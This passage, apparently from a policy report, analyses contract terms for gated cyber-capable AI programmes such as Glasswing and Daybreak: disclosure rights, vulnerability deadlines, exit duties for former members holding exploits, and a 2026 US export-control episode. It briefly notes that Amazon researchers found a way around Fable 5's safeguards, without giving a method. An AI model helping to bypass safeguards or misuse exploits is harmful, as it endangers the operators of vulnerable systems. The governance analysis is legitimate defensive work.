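| The firm does the same work with approval for internal use only | Breach of the programme's limits, but not an attack | The developer has not approved work for clients |
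| Hospital employees prompt the model through the firm's website | Resale of capability, unless the developer has approved it | The client controls the model |
| The firm's staff continue into a supplier's server without the supplier's permission | Misuse | The hospital cannot authorise an attack on someone else's system |
| The firm sells the exploit to an outsider who plans to attack the hospital | Misuse | The buyer gets practical help with an attack |

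A contractor with only the government access described in August could not take this job as ordinary commercial work. It could test the hospital only if the work fell within its approved government scope, for example because a government had validated the hospital as protected infrastructure.

The developer can see little of this directly. Its traffic might show that someone wrote an exploit for a remote login system, and perhaps the address of the target, but not what the hospital had signed or whether the firm later sold the exploit. The supplier would probably be the first to discover an attack on its server, and it might not know that the attacker had used an AI model.

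If the attack damaged the server and the supplier won a claim against OpenAI, the firm could owe OpenAI far more than its $40,000 fee. This could happen even if the hospital had mistakenly told the firm that the server was the hospital's own. Before the test, the firm should therefore get a signed list of the systems it may attack and check who owns each one. It should also record which employee ran the model and who reviewed the results. OpenAI already asks enterprise members to name both people before starting their first project.

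## What may a member tell outsiders?

Since May 2026, Anthropic has generally let members of Project Glasswing reveal their membership and share their findings with outsiders, including other companies, regulators and the press. The original agreements were stricter. Nothing on the public record requires members to share their findings.

### Four kinds of secret

An organisation with a gated model might keep four kinds of information from outsiders, and withholding each kind protects different people.

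| Secret | Whom secrecy protects | Whom it may harm |
|---|---|---|
| That the organisation is a member | The member, since attackers might want its unpublished findings or its access to the model | Customers, and smaller firms that don't know whom to ask for a warning |
| How the model behaves | The developer's business, and the public if the secret is a way around the safeguards | Defenders preparing for similar models, and anyone who wants to check the developer's claims |
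| Which flaws it has found | Users of the faulty software, until they can install a repair | Users who could have protected themselves in the meantime |
| Tools and methods built with the model | The member's investment, and potential victims if the tools also work with unrestricted models | Small security teams that have to build their own |

Developers have been inconsistent about naming members. Anthropic named Glasswing's eleven launch partners but not the other organisations it admitted in April and June. OpenAI publicly listed several large banks and security companies in its programme, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Publicity adds little risk for a large bank that criminals already attack every day. The risk is greater for a regional water company, because attackers who saw its name on the list would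 learn that a lightly defended network may hold details of unrepaired flaws.

The two companies' standard contracts also differ on publicity. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company name a customer unless the customer opts out. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids either side from making any public statement about their relationship without express written permission. A Daybreak member on those terms could report a flaw to the maintainer, but would arguably need OpenAI's permission to announce that it had used Daybreak to find the flaw.

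Some facts about a model's behaviour are safe to publish. In May, Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws that usually sit in a backlog into one severe exploit (quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*). His account gives other defenders a reason to repair minor flaws sooner without pointing attackers to a particular target. A description of a working jailbreak would be much more dangerous.

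Under the standard contracts, a member can probably share its findings. Anthropic and OpenAI both give customers ownership of the model's output, and Anthropic expressly classes it as the customer's confidential information. OpenAI's August addendum has no confidentiality clause of its own and lists responsible disclosure among the activities it does not prohibit. However, OpenAI's business terms define confidential information broadly enough to cover technical matters that one side discloses to the other. That could include unpublished details about a gated model, but probably not a flaw in somebody else's software.

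Tools are harder to classify. A member of OpenAI's programme could probably publish a script that sorts flaw reports, but not a tool that gives outsiders access to the gated model. In June, Anthropic offered the tools it had built for Glasswing's partners to outside security teams, but only on request and only to teams it trusted.

### How Anthropic changed Glasswing's terms

The Glasswing agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders have to infer their contents from press reports and Anthropic's statements. In a Reuters report carried by CNA on 18 May, an Anthropic spokesperson said that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA", but that the agreements included confidentiality protections partners had asked for at the outset. Partners wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them.

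Accounts of the original restrictions differ. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, findings stayed inside the programme and went to Anthropic. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, understood that members could not tell any other organisation about critical flaws. But Quartz (2026) reported that banks with access were passing findings to community and regional banks without it. Perhaps the agreements varied, or Anthropic allowed exceptions, or the smaller banks received only general advice.

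Anthropic's explanation is plausible but incomplete. A member that fears exposure needs the developer to keep quiet, and has no need to bind itself because it can choose not to talk. Yet Anthropic had to tell partners that they could now disclose things, which implies that the agreements had restricted them too. Partners may have wanted to restrict each other, for example to stop one from publicising a flaw in another's product. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons to control what members said.

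Gottheimer explained his objection in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reproduced in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). He argued that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that rely on similar software, since many of them would never get the model or could not afford to use it. He accepted that members should vet whom they told. He also asked OpenAI to let its members share serious findings, and opposed any contract that would hinder disclosure to the Department of Homeland Security or the intelligence agencies.

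It is doubtful that Anthropic made the change in response to the letter, though Gottheimer's office presented it that way. Anthropic began telling partners about the new terms in the week before 18 May, and Quartz reports that Gottheimer sent the letter on 18 May. Anthropic could have heard of his concerns earlier. It also faced competition from OpenAI, which had announced Daybreak the week before and, in Gizmodo's view, was much less secretive about it from the start.

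Under the revised terms, partners may generally disclose their involvement and share findings, best practices, tools and code. The possible recipients Anthropic listed are security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. This is wider than Gottheimer's request, which concerned trusted organisations. The list of what partners may share does not expressly mention how the model behaves, but Cloudflare published its account on the day the change became public.

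The change also made Anthropic less of a bottleneck. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* pointed out that keeping the company at the centre of disclosure could have slowed the process, especially if members kept finding flaws at a high rate. The Next Web objected that members would still learn of flaws before everyone else. Because members share at their own discretion, they can now also choose whom to warn. Under the terms as reported, a bank could warn a supplier it depends on and leave a competitor exposed.

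### How long should a flaw stay secret?

Secrecy is easiest to defend before a repair exists. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Latta. Publishing the details then would have helped attackers more than users. But users can sometimes protect themselves without a repair, by switching off a feature or blocking certain network traffic, and they can do so only if someone warns them.

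Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between these two concerns. The finder tells the maintainer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, usually of up to 90 days. A member would break this practice by keeping a flaw secret indefinitely or publishing it immediately. Anthropic's revised terms require partners to follow "responsible-disclosure norms", and Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* expected them to start many new 90-day disclosure periods. But the terms as reported set no deadline, so if two members found the same flaw, one might publish after 30 days while the other still expected a 90-day delay.

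A 90-day limit makes sense only if outsiders are unlikely to find the flaw first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers have a 1% chance each week of finding a particular flaw on their own, which gives them about a 12% chance over 90 days. If better AI models raise the weekly chance to 10%, the 90-day chance rises to about 74%, and even a 30-day wait leaves a 36% chance. Anthropic and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, both report that such rediscovery is becoming more likely.

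Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter disclosure deadlines in November. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, wrote that Project Zero would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix was ready, and would cut that period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets limits of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. This policy applies to flaws that Anthropic finds itself. It does not bind members, though it may influence what they regard as the norm.

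Shorter deadlines help only if maintainers repair flaws faster or users take other precautions. Otherwise the finder reveals an unrepaired flaw to every attacker on day 30. Software vendors told Project Zero that strict deadlines could also make them fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up".

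Anthropic's record partly supports these objections. According to the security company VulnCheck, by June Anthropic had not published 10 findings that were past its 90-day limit. In November it still had overdue reports of serious flaws and gave the maintainers another 30 days. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 629 of them (Anthropic, 2026). Many projects would therefore probably miss a 30-day deadline too.

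Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows for delay. A maintainer that is making progress can get another 14 days, and Anthropic will negotiate a timeline for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the target falls to seven days. The new limits do not cover findings that no human has reviewed, and Zorz (2026) noted in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic gave no deadline for those. Members that scan large amounts of code may have many such findings.

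Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about how long to withhold a flaw's technical details after it is patched. Project Zero used to wait 30 days so that users could install the patch, but it dropped this delay because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days before it publishes full details. This wait may stop less capable attackers, but users should be told without delay that the flaw exists, so that they have a reason to install the patch quickly.

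### A bank finds a flaw in a shared library

Suppose a bank in Glasswing uses the model to check its payment software and finds a serious flaw in an open-source library (reusable code that other programs include). Thousands of firms use the library, and a few volunteers maintain it. The table shows whom the bank could tell, though the original terms are known only from incomplete accounts.

| Recipient | Original terms, as reported | Revised terms, as reported |
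|---|---|---|
| The library's maintainers | Unclear. The finding would go to Anthropic, which could pass it on | Yes |
| Other Glasswing members | Unclear. Gottheimer described a ban, but other accounts describe sharing within the programme | Yes |
| A small bank outside Glasswing | Apparently not, though some banks reportedly did this | Yes |
| The bank's regulator | Apparently not by choice. Any exception for legal duties is not public | Yes |
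| The press and public | No | Yes, if the bank follows responsible-disclosure norms |

American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* described the change as especially important for community and regional banks, because JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. Other banks had to rely on JPMorganChase, or on a member Anthropic had not named, to tell them about flaws in software they also used.

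The bank should tell the maintainers first, since only they can repair the library for everyone. Next, it might warn the security chief of a small credit union that pays an outside company to run its computers. A Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label on that warning would restrict the credit union but not the bank, which is the source. The table uses FIRST's definitions.

| Label | Whom the security chief may tell | What happens in this case |
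|---|---|---|
| RED | Nobody else | The chief cannot explain the danger to the staff who would deal with it |
| AMBER+STRICT | Credit union staff who need to know | Staff can act, but cannot tell the outside computer company why |
| AMBER | Also any clients of the credit union's security services who need to know | The computer company is a supplier, not a client, so it is still left out |
| GREEN | The wider cybersecurity community | Thousands of people may learn of an unrepaired flaw |
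| CLEAR | Anyone | The warning can reach every user, which makes sense once a repair is available |

FS-ISAC's version of AMBER would solve this if the computer company had a contractual duty of confidentiality. Under FIRST's version, the bank could use AMBER+STRICT and expressly allow the credit union to tell its supplier.

The bank must also decide how many firms to warn before a repair is ready. If it told two people at each of 5,000 firms, and each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the flaw, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one leak. It could reduce the damage from a leak by sending only advice, such as turning off one of the library's features, though even that would give an attacker a clue. A wide early warning therefore makes most sense when the advice fully protects those who follow it, or when attacks have already begun.

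Once the bank has protected its own systems, it may see little benefit in telling anyone else about the flaw. Reporting it takes staff time, and the bank's lawyers may worry about revealing that it ran vulnerable software. A developer could require members to report serious flaws to maintainers within a few days, while letting members decide whether to warn others.

### Regulators and staff who raise concerns

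A confidentiality clause should always allow a member to make disclosures that the law requires. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms both do this. Anthropic's commercial terms let a customer disclose the company's confidential information when a law, court or administrative order requires it. The customer must promptly notify Anthropic, unless expressly prohibited, and "fully cooperate" with its efforts to prevent or narrow the disclosure. OpenAI's services agreement requires only reasonable efforts to notify the company beforehand, where the law permits.

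These exceptions matter more for information about the model than for findings, which already belong to the customer under the standard terms. Suppose a bank must report a security incident within two days, and the incident began when the gated model got around its safeguards. The bank could report it under either exception, but under Anthropic's terms it might then have to help the developer limit what the regulator learns about the developer's own product. A better clause would require the customer to notify the developer, but not to help it narrow a report to a safety regulator.

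Neither exception covers a voluntary report, such as an answer to a regulator's informal question or a warning about a danger that no law requires the member to report. In May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury urged financial firms to take "active steps" against the cyber risks of advanced AI, according to American Banker, but imposed no new rules. A British bank that wanted to discuss a finding with its regulator might therefore have had no legal duty to cite. Glasswing's revised terms do allow partners to share findings with regulators voluntarily. Access programmes could extend that permission to concerns about the model itself.

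An exception for legal duties also creates a risk. Wording that lets a bank inform its regulator would also let a member in China comply with the flaw-reporting rule that led Microsoft to limit what it shares there.

Employees who raise safety concerns have less protection in these contracts. Neither company's confidentiality section has an exception for them. Both sections let a member share the developer's confidential information with staff who need it and who are bound by similar duties of secrecy. The member is responsible if those staff break their duties, which gives it a reason to discourage them from talking to outsiders, even about real dangers. Whistleblower laws may protect some employees regardless of the contract, but that probably depends on the country and the kind of wrongdoing.

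Suppose an analyst at a testing firm sees colleagues use a gated model to attack systems that no client has authorised them to test. OpenAI's addendum requires the firm to report this, but the managers who would make the report may have ordered the attacks. The contract should let the analyst go directly to the developer, a regulator or a lawyer, and forbid the firm from retaliating. If the concern is about the developer's own conduct, the analyst should be able to go to the regulator without first telling the developer. The analyst could identify the targets and dates without attaching a working exploit, which would limit the harm if the report leaked.

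## What still binds a member that leaves or is removed?

A member that leaves OpenAI's or Anthropic's programme loses access to the gated model but can keep almost everything it made with it. After exit, the companies' published contracts mainly protect the developer's secrets and money. None requires a former member to delete its findings, keep them secret or finish reporting them to maintainers. The private terms may go further. Anthropic says in its *Service Specific Terms* that it will show applicants any additional programme terms before they get access.

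### The ways out

An organisation can leave an access programme and remain an ordinary customer, or it can end its whole contract with the developer. The table covers both cases. OpenAI's column combines the August addendum with the May 2025 version of its services agreement. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI replaced that version with one that took effect on 1 January 2026.

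| Way out | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation | No general right to end the contract early, though a member can stop using the gated model | At any time, by giving notice |
| Expiry | At the end of the term on the order form, unless it renews | No fixed end date in the standard terms |
| Suspension | Whenever OpenAI considers it necessary to protect its services or business | For suspected violations, attacks on the service, legal obstacles or a large rise in costs |
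| Removal for breach | From the programme at once; from the main contract if the customer does not correct the breach within 30 days | From the programme if Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies; from the main contract after 30 days, as at OpenAI |
| Takeover | The contract can pass to a buyer of substantially the whole business, with 30 days' notice | The contract cannot pass to a buyer without Anthropic's consent |
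| Closure or replacement of the programme | No separate clause | With whatever notice the programme terms provide, which may be none |

A suspended member still owes every duty in its contract, but once the contract ends, it owes only the duties that survive termination. A developer that distrusts a member therefore has a reason to suspend it first and settle what will happen to its findings before ending the contract. Anthropic can also narrow a member's access without withdrawing it. A red team moved down to Defense Access would still have the exploits it wrote in the higher tier.

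Leaving can be expensive. OpenAI may end programme access "without refund". If the whole services agreement ends, OpenAI can also demand the unpaid part of any minimum the customer promised to spend. A hospital that had promised $600,000 and paid $200,000 would immediately owe the other $400,000. OpenAI can't demand this if the customer ended the agreement because of OpenAI's breach.

US federal agencies have more protection. Under a version of the agreement that the government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026, OpenAI may suspend a customer only when the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, and must keep providing the service during a contract dispute. It is unclear how these terms fit with the much broader right to end access in the addendum.

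When a programme closes or changes its name, members may not know which promises still apply. Glasswing members that still use their earlier models under the earlier terms presumably keep their old duties. Members of the new programme can download their application and terms from Anthropic's portal. They would be wise to do so before they leave, because they may need to prove years later what they agreed to.

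### When someone buys the member

Neither company's rules on transferring a contract reliably cover a change of owner. Anthropic requires its consent before a customer transfers its contract to another company. But a buyer often acquires a company's shares, which leaves the member as the same legal entity, so it usually doesn't need to transfer its contract. OpenAI's rule on keeping the application form up to date would reveal a sale only if the sale made an answer wrong.

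After a member is sold, the buyer's staff may also want to use the model. OpenAI ordinarily lets companies under common ownership share an account, which would include the new parent company, but the addendum limits the gated model to the member's own personnel. A developer could avoid relying on this distinction by requiring members to report any change of control and pausing access until it has checked the new owner.

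That would protect the model but not the findings. Because the member owns the model's output, a buyer can acquire a list of unpatched flaws along with the member's other assets. The same could happen in a bankruptcy. OpenAI may end its agreement with an insolvent customer, but whoever sells the company's assets might not realise that an old laptop contains working exploits. An exit clause should therefore require the member to secure or delete such material before any sale.

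### What the standard contracts keep in force

The parts of Anthropic's commercial terms that survive termination include those on confidentiality, fees, disputes and indemnities, and any provision that "must survive to fulfill its essential purpose". The confidentiality duty has no end date. Either side can ask the other to destroy its confidential information, except for backups and legally required copies.

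These duties do little to control findings, because Anthropic treats a model's outputs as the customer's confidential information. A former member can therefore ask Anthropic to destroy its copy of a finding, but Anthropic can't use the same clause to make the member destroy its own. The member's right is also limited, because Anthropic's rule on retaining data for safety reviews overrides the commercial terms where they conflict.

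OpenAI's May 2025 agreement does not list confidentiality among the terms that survive termination. This may have been an oversight, since OpenAI's older business terms expressly kept confidentiality in force, as does the 2026 federal version. Without such a term, a former member might argue that it no longer has to protect OpenAI's secrets, and OpenAI might argue the same about the member's findings. Trade secret law could still protect some of this information, but a clear clause would be safer.

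OpenAI promised in the same agreement to delete a former customer's content within 30 days, unless the law required it to keep the content or the customer agreed otherwise. An automated summary by ConductAtlas gives the same period for the current version. OpenAI may keep content that broke its rules. If it has suspended or removed the customer, it may also share information about that content where reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm, which could let it warn the target of an attack. However, an exploit that a member wrote for an authorised test would not break the rules, so OpenAI would normally delete its copy while the former member kept one.

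The customer's own duty to delete is much narrower. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November, require a departing customer to permanently delete "Licensed Materials", which are software and other files that OpenAI supplies for use on the customer's systems. The duty does not cover what the model wrote, so a testing firm would have to remove OpenAI's software from its servers but could keep an exploit the model produced. OpenAI's addendum and Anthropic's help page for its cyber programme contain no duty to return or delete findings. FS-ISAC and WaterISAC, by contrast, can both require members to return what they received.

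Some financial duties also survive. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer must cover OpenAI's losses from claims by third parties related to the customer's content, which includes the model's output. If a former member's exploit leaked and a victim successfully sued OpenAI, the former member might have to cover OpenAI's losses. Anthropic's equivalent clause covers the customer's inputs and prohibited uses of the service, but not outputs as such. Neither clause gives the victim a direct claim against the former member.

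For other breaches, a former member's liability may fall to zero. OpenAI's main agreement generally caps liability at what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or breaches of the addendum. A former member that carelessly revealed a secret 13 months after its last payment would therefore have a cap of zero, even if the duty of confidentiality had survived. Anthropic also limits liability to fees from the "previous 12 months", which could have the same effect. Its terms leave it free to ask a court to stop a disclosure, but it would have to learn of the plan in time.

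### What revoking credentials cannot undo

After its account is disabled, a former member still has the findings and exploits it saved. Similarly, when Microsoft expelled DPTech, it could only stop sending the company new warnings.

A script that sends each file in a program to the gated model will stop working once the account closes, but its owner may be able to connect it to another model by changing a few lines. The remaining danger depends on how capable the replacement model is. The script may also contain instructions that the security team refined over months, and these could make a weaker model more effective.

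Saved outputs can be useful even when they contain no finished exploit. A transcript might show which approaches failed, which part of a program looked suspicious and how two minor flaws could be combined. A former member could also use a large collection of transcripts to train another model. Deleting the transcripts afterwards would not remove what that model had learned, so the former member would have to delete the model as well.

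Both developers restrict training of this kind, but it is unclear whether the restrictions outlast the contract. OpenAI forbids customers to use outputs to develop competing models, except for tools that sort or classify data and stay inside the company. The May 2025 agreement did not list this rule among the terms that survive the contract's end. Anthropic forbids customers to access its services to train competing models. A former member that first thought of training one after leaving could argue that it had never accessed the service for that purpose. Anthropic might reply that the ban must outlast the contract to serve its purpose.

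Revoking access also hampers defenders, because the former member can no longer use the model to check whether a repair works or whether a similar flaw exists nearby. The developer can no longer see what the organisation is doing. If a member leaves on good terms, the developer could give it a few more weeks of access, only for work on existing findings. After a removal for misuse, the developer could offer a service that returns repairs without letting the organisation prompt the model, as Claude Security does.

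### A water company leaves with 40 findings

Suppose a water company resigns from an access programme after a year. Maintainers have patched 15 of its 40 findings. The company has reported another 18 that are still unpatched, and has not yet reported the other seven. It also has six working exploits, some scanning scripts, a folder of transcripts, and a small model that it trained on the transcripts to sort security alerts. The duties below are proposals, and the periods are illustrative.

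| What the company holds | Can the developer recall it? | Duty needed | How long | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login credentials | Yes, by disabling them | Stop using them and remove them from scripts | Permanently | The developer's logs show further attempts to log in |
| 15 patched findings | No, but there is little need | Install the patches and withhold exploit details while others update | 30 days after each patch | Compare the company's list with public notices |
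| 25 unpatched findings | No | Report the last seven before leaving, and share details only with people who can repair the flaws or protect systems | Until 30 days after each patch, with a final date if none appears | Ask maintainers to confirm that they received the reports |
| Six exploits | No | Keep them on an isolated computer, use them only to test repairs, then delete them | Until the company has tested each repair | A signed statement and perhaps an inspection, though neither rules out hidden copies |
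| Scanning scripts | Partly, since they lose the gated model but may work with another | Remove exploit code and details of unpatched flaws | Until patches exist for those flaws | Review the code |
| Saved transcripts | No; the developer can delete only its own copies | Delete everything that the company does not need for open findings | Until 30 days after the last patch | Search agreed storage systems, which would miss personal copies |
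| The trained model | No | Keep it inside the company, and delete it if it reveals unpatched flaws | Until patches exist for those flaws | Test it with prompts, although a clean result proves little |
| Staff knowledge | No | Keep specific flaws secret, but leave general skills unrestricted | The same period as for each flaw | Signed promises and exit interviews; there is no direct check |

The company should not have to delete everything on its last day, because it still runs the vulnerable equipment and needs its list of flaws to know which pumps to isolate and which repairs to chase. The more urgent duty is to report the last seven flaws, because no maintainer can start work on them until they are reported.

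If the maintainers patch five flaws a month, they will finish in five months and the last secrecy duty will end a month later. But if two of the flaws are in controllers whose manufacturer no longer exists, those flaws will never be patched, and a secrecy duty that ends only after a patch would last forever. The company and the developer could instead agree on a final date, perhaps a year after exit, by which the company must warn other users and tell them how to isolate or replace the controllers. The warning would not have to include an exploit.

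The company should make its list before the developer deletes its records, which at OpenAI would normally happen within 30 days of the contract ending. To avoid revealing the flaws to the developer, the company could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its report on each flaw, as Anthropic did with its own early discoveries, along with the date it told the maintainer. The fingerprints would prove that each listed report existed on a given date, but not that the list was complete.

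These duties assume that the company cooperates. If the developer had removed it for planning attacks, its promise to delete exploits would offer little protection, and the best defence would be to fix the 25 flaws quickly. The developer might have details of some of them in its logs, but under Anthropic's standard terms those details are the customer's confidential information, and Anthropic apparently can't pass them to a maintainer without the customer's agreement or a legal duty. Members should therefore agree when they join that, if the developer removes them for misuse, it may report their unpatched findings to the maintainers. This may be the most useful exit clause, because it doesn't depend on the former member's cooperation.

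### Staff who leave while the organisation stays

Staff will leave member organisations far more often than the organisations leave the scheme. If a fifth of a 75-person red team changes jobs each year, 15 people a year leave knowing what the model found. The developer has a contract only with their employer, so it usually can't enforce secrecy against them directly.

The member can disable a departing employee's login the same day. OpenAI forbids people to share login credentials, so the member can remove one person without interrupting everyone else. API keys are riskier because an employee can copy one and take it home. Anthropic limits keys for its lowest tier to seven days, so a forgotten copy soon stops working.

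The public terms are less detailed about telling the developer when someone leaves a member organisation. OpenAI's form asks for a primary contact, so a member would have to report that person's departure, but probably not an ordinary tester's. Anthropic asks in-house red teams for their leader's name and an approximate headcount. Neither company's published programme rules require an exit interview or a promise from each user to keep unpatched flaws secret.

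OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* sets stricter rules for its subcontractors. A subcontractor must periodically confirm that its staffing plan is accurate, train the people on it at least once a year, and bind them in writing to confidentiality. They may not work on similar services for another AI laboratory at the same time without OpenAI's written approval. An access programme could likewise ask members for an up-to-date list of users and a signed confidentiality promise from each one. The promise should name the employer's unpatched findings and explain when secrecy ends, so that users know what they may discuss in their next job.

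Contractors need an extra rule because they may work for several clients in the same month. A contractor who finds a flaw in one water company's controllers may see the same controllers at another company a week later. Strict secrecy would force the contractor to leave the second company exposed. The first client could instead agree in advance that the contractor may recommend protective steps to others without revealing where they found the flaw.

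### Objections to stronger exit duties

Secrecy duties can delay warnings, because a former member that is unsure what it may say will probably ask its lawyers, who may find silence safer. This objection is a good reason to reject a blanket ban on disclosure. It is much weaker against a duty that always permits reports to maintainers, regulators and operators who need to protect themselves, and that ends soon after a patch appears. Setting a final date for secrecy about unpatched flaws also prevents a slow maintainer from keeping everyone quiet indefinitely.

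Continuing duties might make it harder for staff to change jobs. A tester can't forget how to recognise a particular type of flaw, and a competitor would be hiring them for that skill. A ban on working for competitors would be excessive, and some places, including California, generally refuse to enforce such bans. A duty limited to identified, unpatched flaws would still let the tester start the new job immediately. If the new employer asks the tester to examine the same product, the tester could decline that assignment until a patch is available.

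Exit duties may also discourage organisations from joining, especially small ones. A five-person testing firm that expects years of inspections might choose an open-weight model, which has no exit duties or monitoring. Defenders would then have a weaker tool, and the developer would know less about how people were using AI to find flaws. Developers can limit this problem by basing a member's exit duties on what it still holds. A firm that reported its findings promptly and deleted its exploits might only have to sign a one-page statement, while the water company would send updates until its list was empty. Some firms would still stay away, and more will as open models improve.

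Nobody can enforce exit duties against a former member determined to cheat. It can keep an exploit on a memory stick and sign a false statement. If attackers later use the same flaw, that wouldn't prove a leak, because they may have found it independently. The duties are still useful with honest but disorganised members, which might otherwise forget about a folder of exploits on an old server. They also give the developer a legal basis for acting when it does find evidence of a breach.

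Developers can reduce their reliance on exit duties by requiring most of this work during membership, when a member can still lose access. For example, a developer could require a report every three months on each unpatched finding and make continued access depend on it. It could also require members to delete each exploit once they have tested the repair. A member that had followed these rules for a year would have a much smaller stock of dangerous material when it resigned, even if it then ignored every exit duty.

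## How much power do governments hold over the membership list?

In June 2026 the US government wrote a letter that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 for everyone, and two weeks later it approved the organisations that could regain access. The US government's regular role in choosing members is formally voluntary. To learn about the flaws members find, it relies on legal protections for those who share them. Other governments have much less influence over American developers.

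### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company's chief executive that it now needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, says the requirement applied "until further notice" and that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

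The order also applied inside the United States. Under export law, giving a foreign national in the country access to controlled technology can count as an export, known as a deemed export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that a company might also have to stop its internal software from passing their requests to the models. An American bank in Project Glasswing would therefore have had to keep Mythos 5 from a Canadian analyst in its New York office. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

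The government and Anthropic gave different reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that the models could be used by or diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic believed the order was prompted by Amazon researchers' discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the method had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. But this bypass doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The fear of diversion explains that better, since an employee or a thief could pass on what a member gets from the model.

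Earlier cooperation had not protected Anthropic from the restrictions. Business Standard's *US saw risk of Anthropic AI models being used by foreign military* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Fable 5 remained unavailable and that Anthropic was restoring access for an "approved set of providers". The News International put the number at over 100 organisations, and *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) described the recipients as companies and agencies. About 200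 firms had used the earlier Mythos model through Glasswing, so many members were still waiting for access.

Wingrove and Metz do not name the approved organisations or mention whether those organisations' foreign employees could use the model. If the rule of 12 June still applied to those employees, each organisation would have had to check every user's nationality. Wingrove and Metz also do not describe a specific power to revoke the approval. But Lutnick had imposed the restrictions by letter, with no end date, so he could presumably have narrowed the list by letter too.

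The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on both models on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had blocked most uses of the method Amazon found, which also caused more false alarms. It had also agreed to give the government expanded early access to models that could affect national security, and to share information about jailbreaks and misuse.

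| Date | Government action | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | Glasswing members | The public |
| 12 June | Licence required for any foreign national | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Approval of "certain trusted partners" | Over 100 US organisations | Nobody |
| 30 June | Restrictions lifted | The approved organisations, with others to follow | The public, once Anthropic restored service |

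The old membership list was not restored immediately. Anthropic said it was still working to bring Mythos 5 to more Glasswing members and hoped to include foreign ones. It is unclear whether the company or officials caused the delay.

### Power in law and power in practice

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. According to an expert cited by Reuters, the department had never used that power before. Other specialists doubted that it applied, because customers use the models only over the internet and the export regulations don't control such remote access. Anthropic complied and the restrictions ended after 18 days, so the episode did not settle whether the power applied.

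A company may obey an order it thinks is unlawful if the penalties are severe and it needs the government's goodwill. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. It was also in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had declared it a supply-chain risk in March after they failed to agree on limits to military use of its models.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the US government doesn't always need a legal order to control who can use a model. On the day of the partial approval for Mythos 5, OpenAI said it would offer a preview of GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Wingrove and Metz reported that OpenAI did this at the administration's request and planned a wider release in the following weeks. The reports mention no legal order, but the government had a veto over who could use the model during that short period.

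Members had little protection in either case. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend service for legal reasons, so a hospital that lost Mythos 5 in the middle of a security review probably had no claim against the company. Andrew Bloster of the software security firm Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders were now wary of depending on AI services that could disappear from the global market. A member can prepare by saving the details it needs to finish repairs and by testing a second model.

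The admission checks that developers have introduced since June could make a future order less disruptive, because photo ID may show an applicant's nationality. But administrators can add users themselves, so Anthropic would still have to rely on members to identify their foreign staff or else shut everyone out again.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

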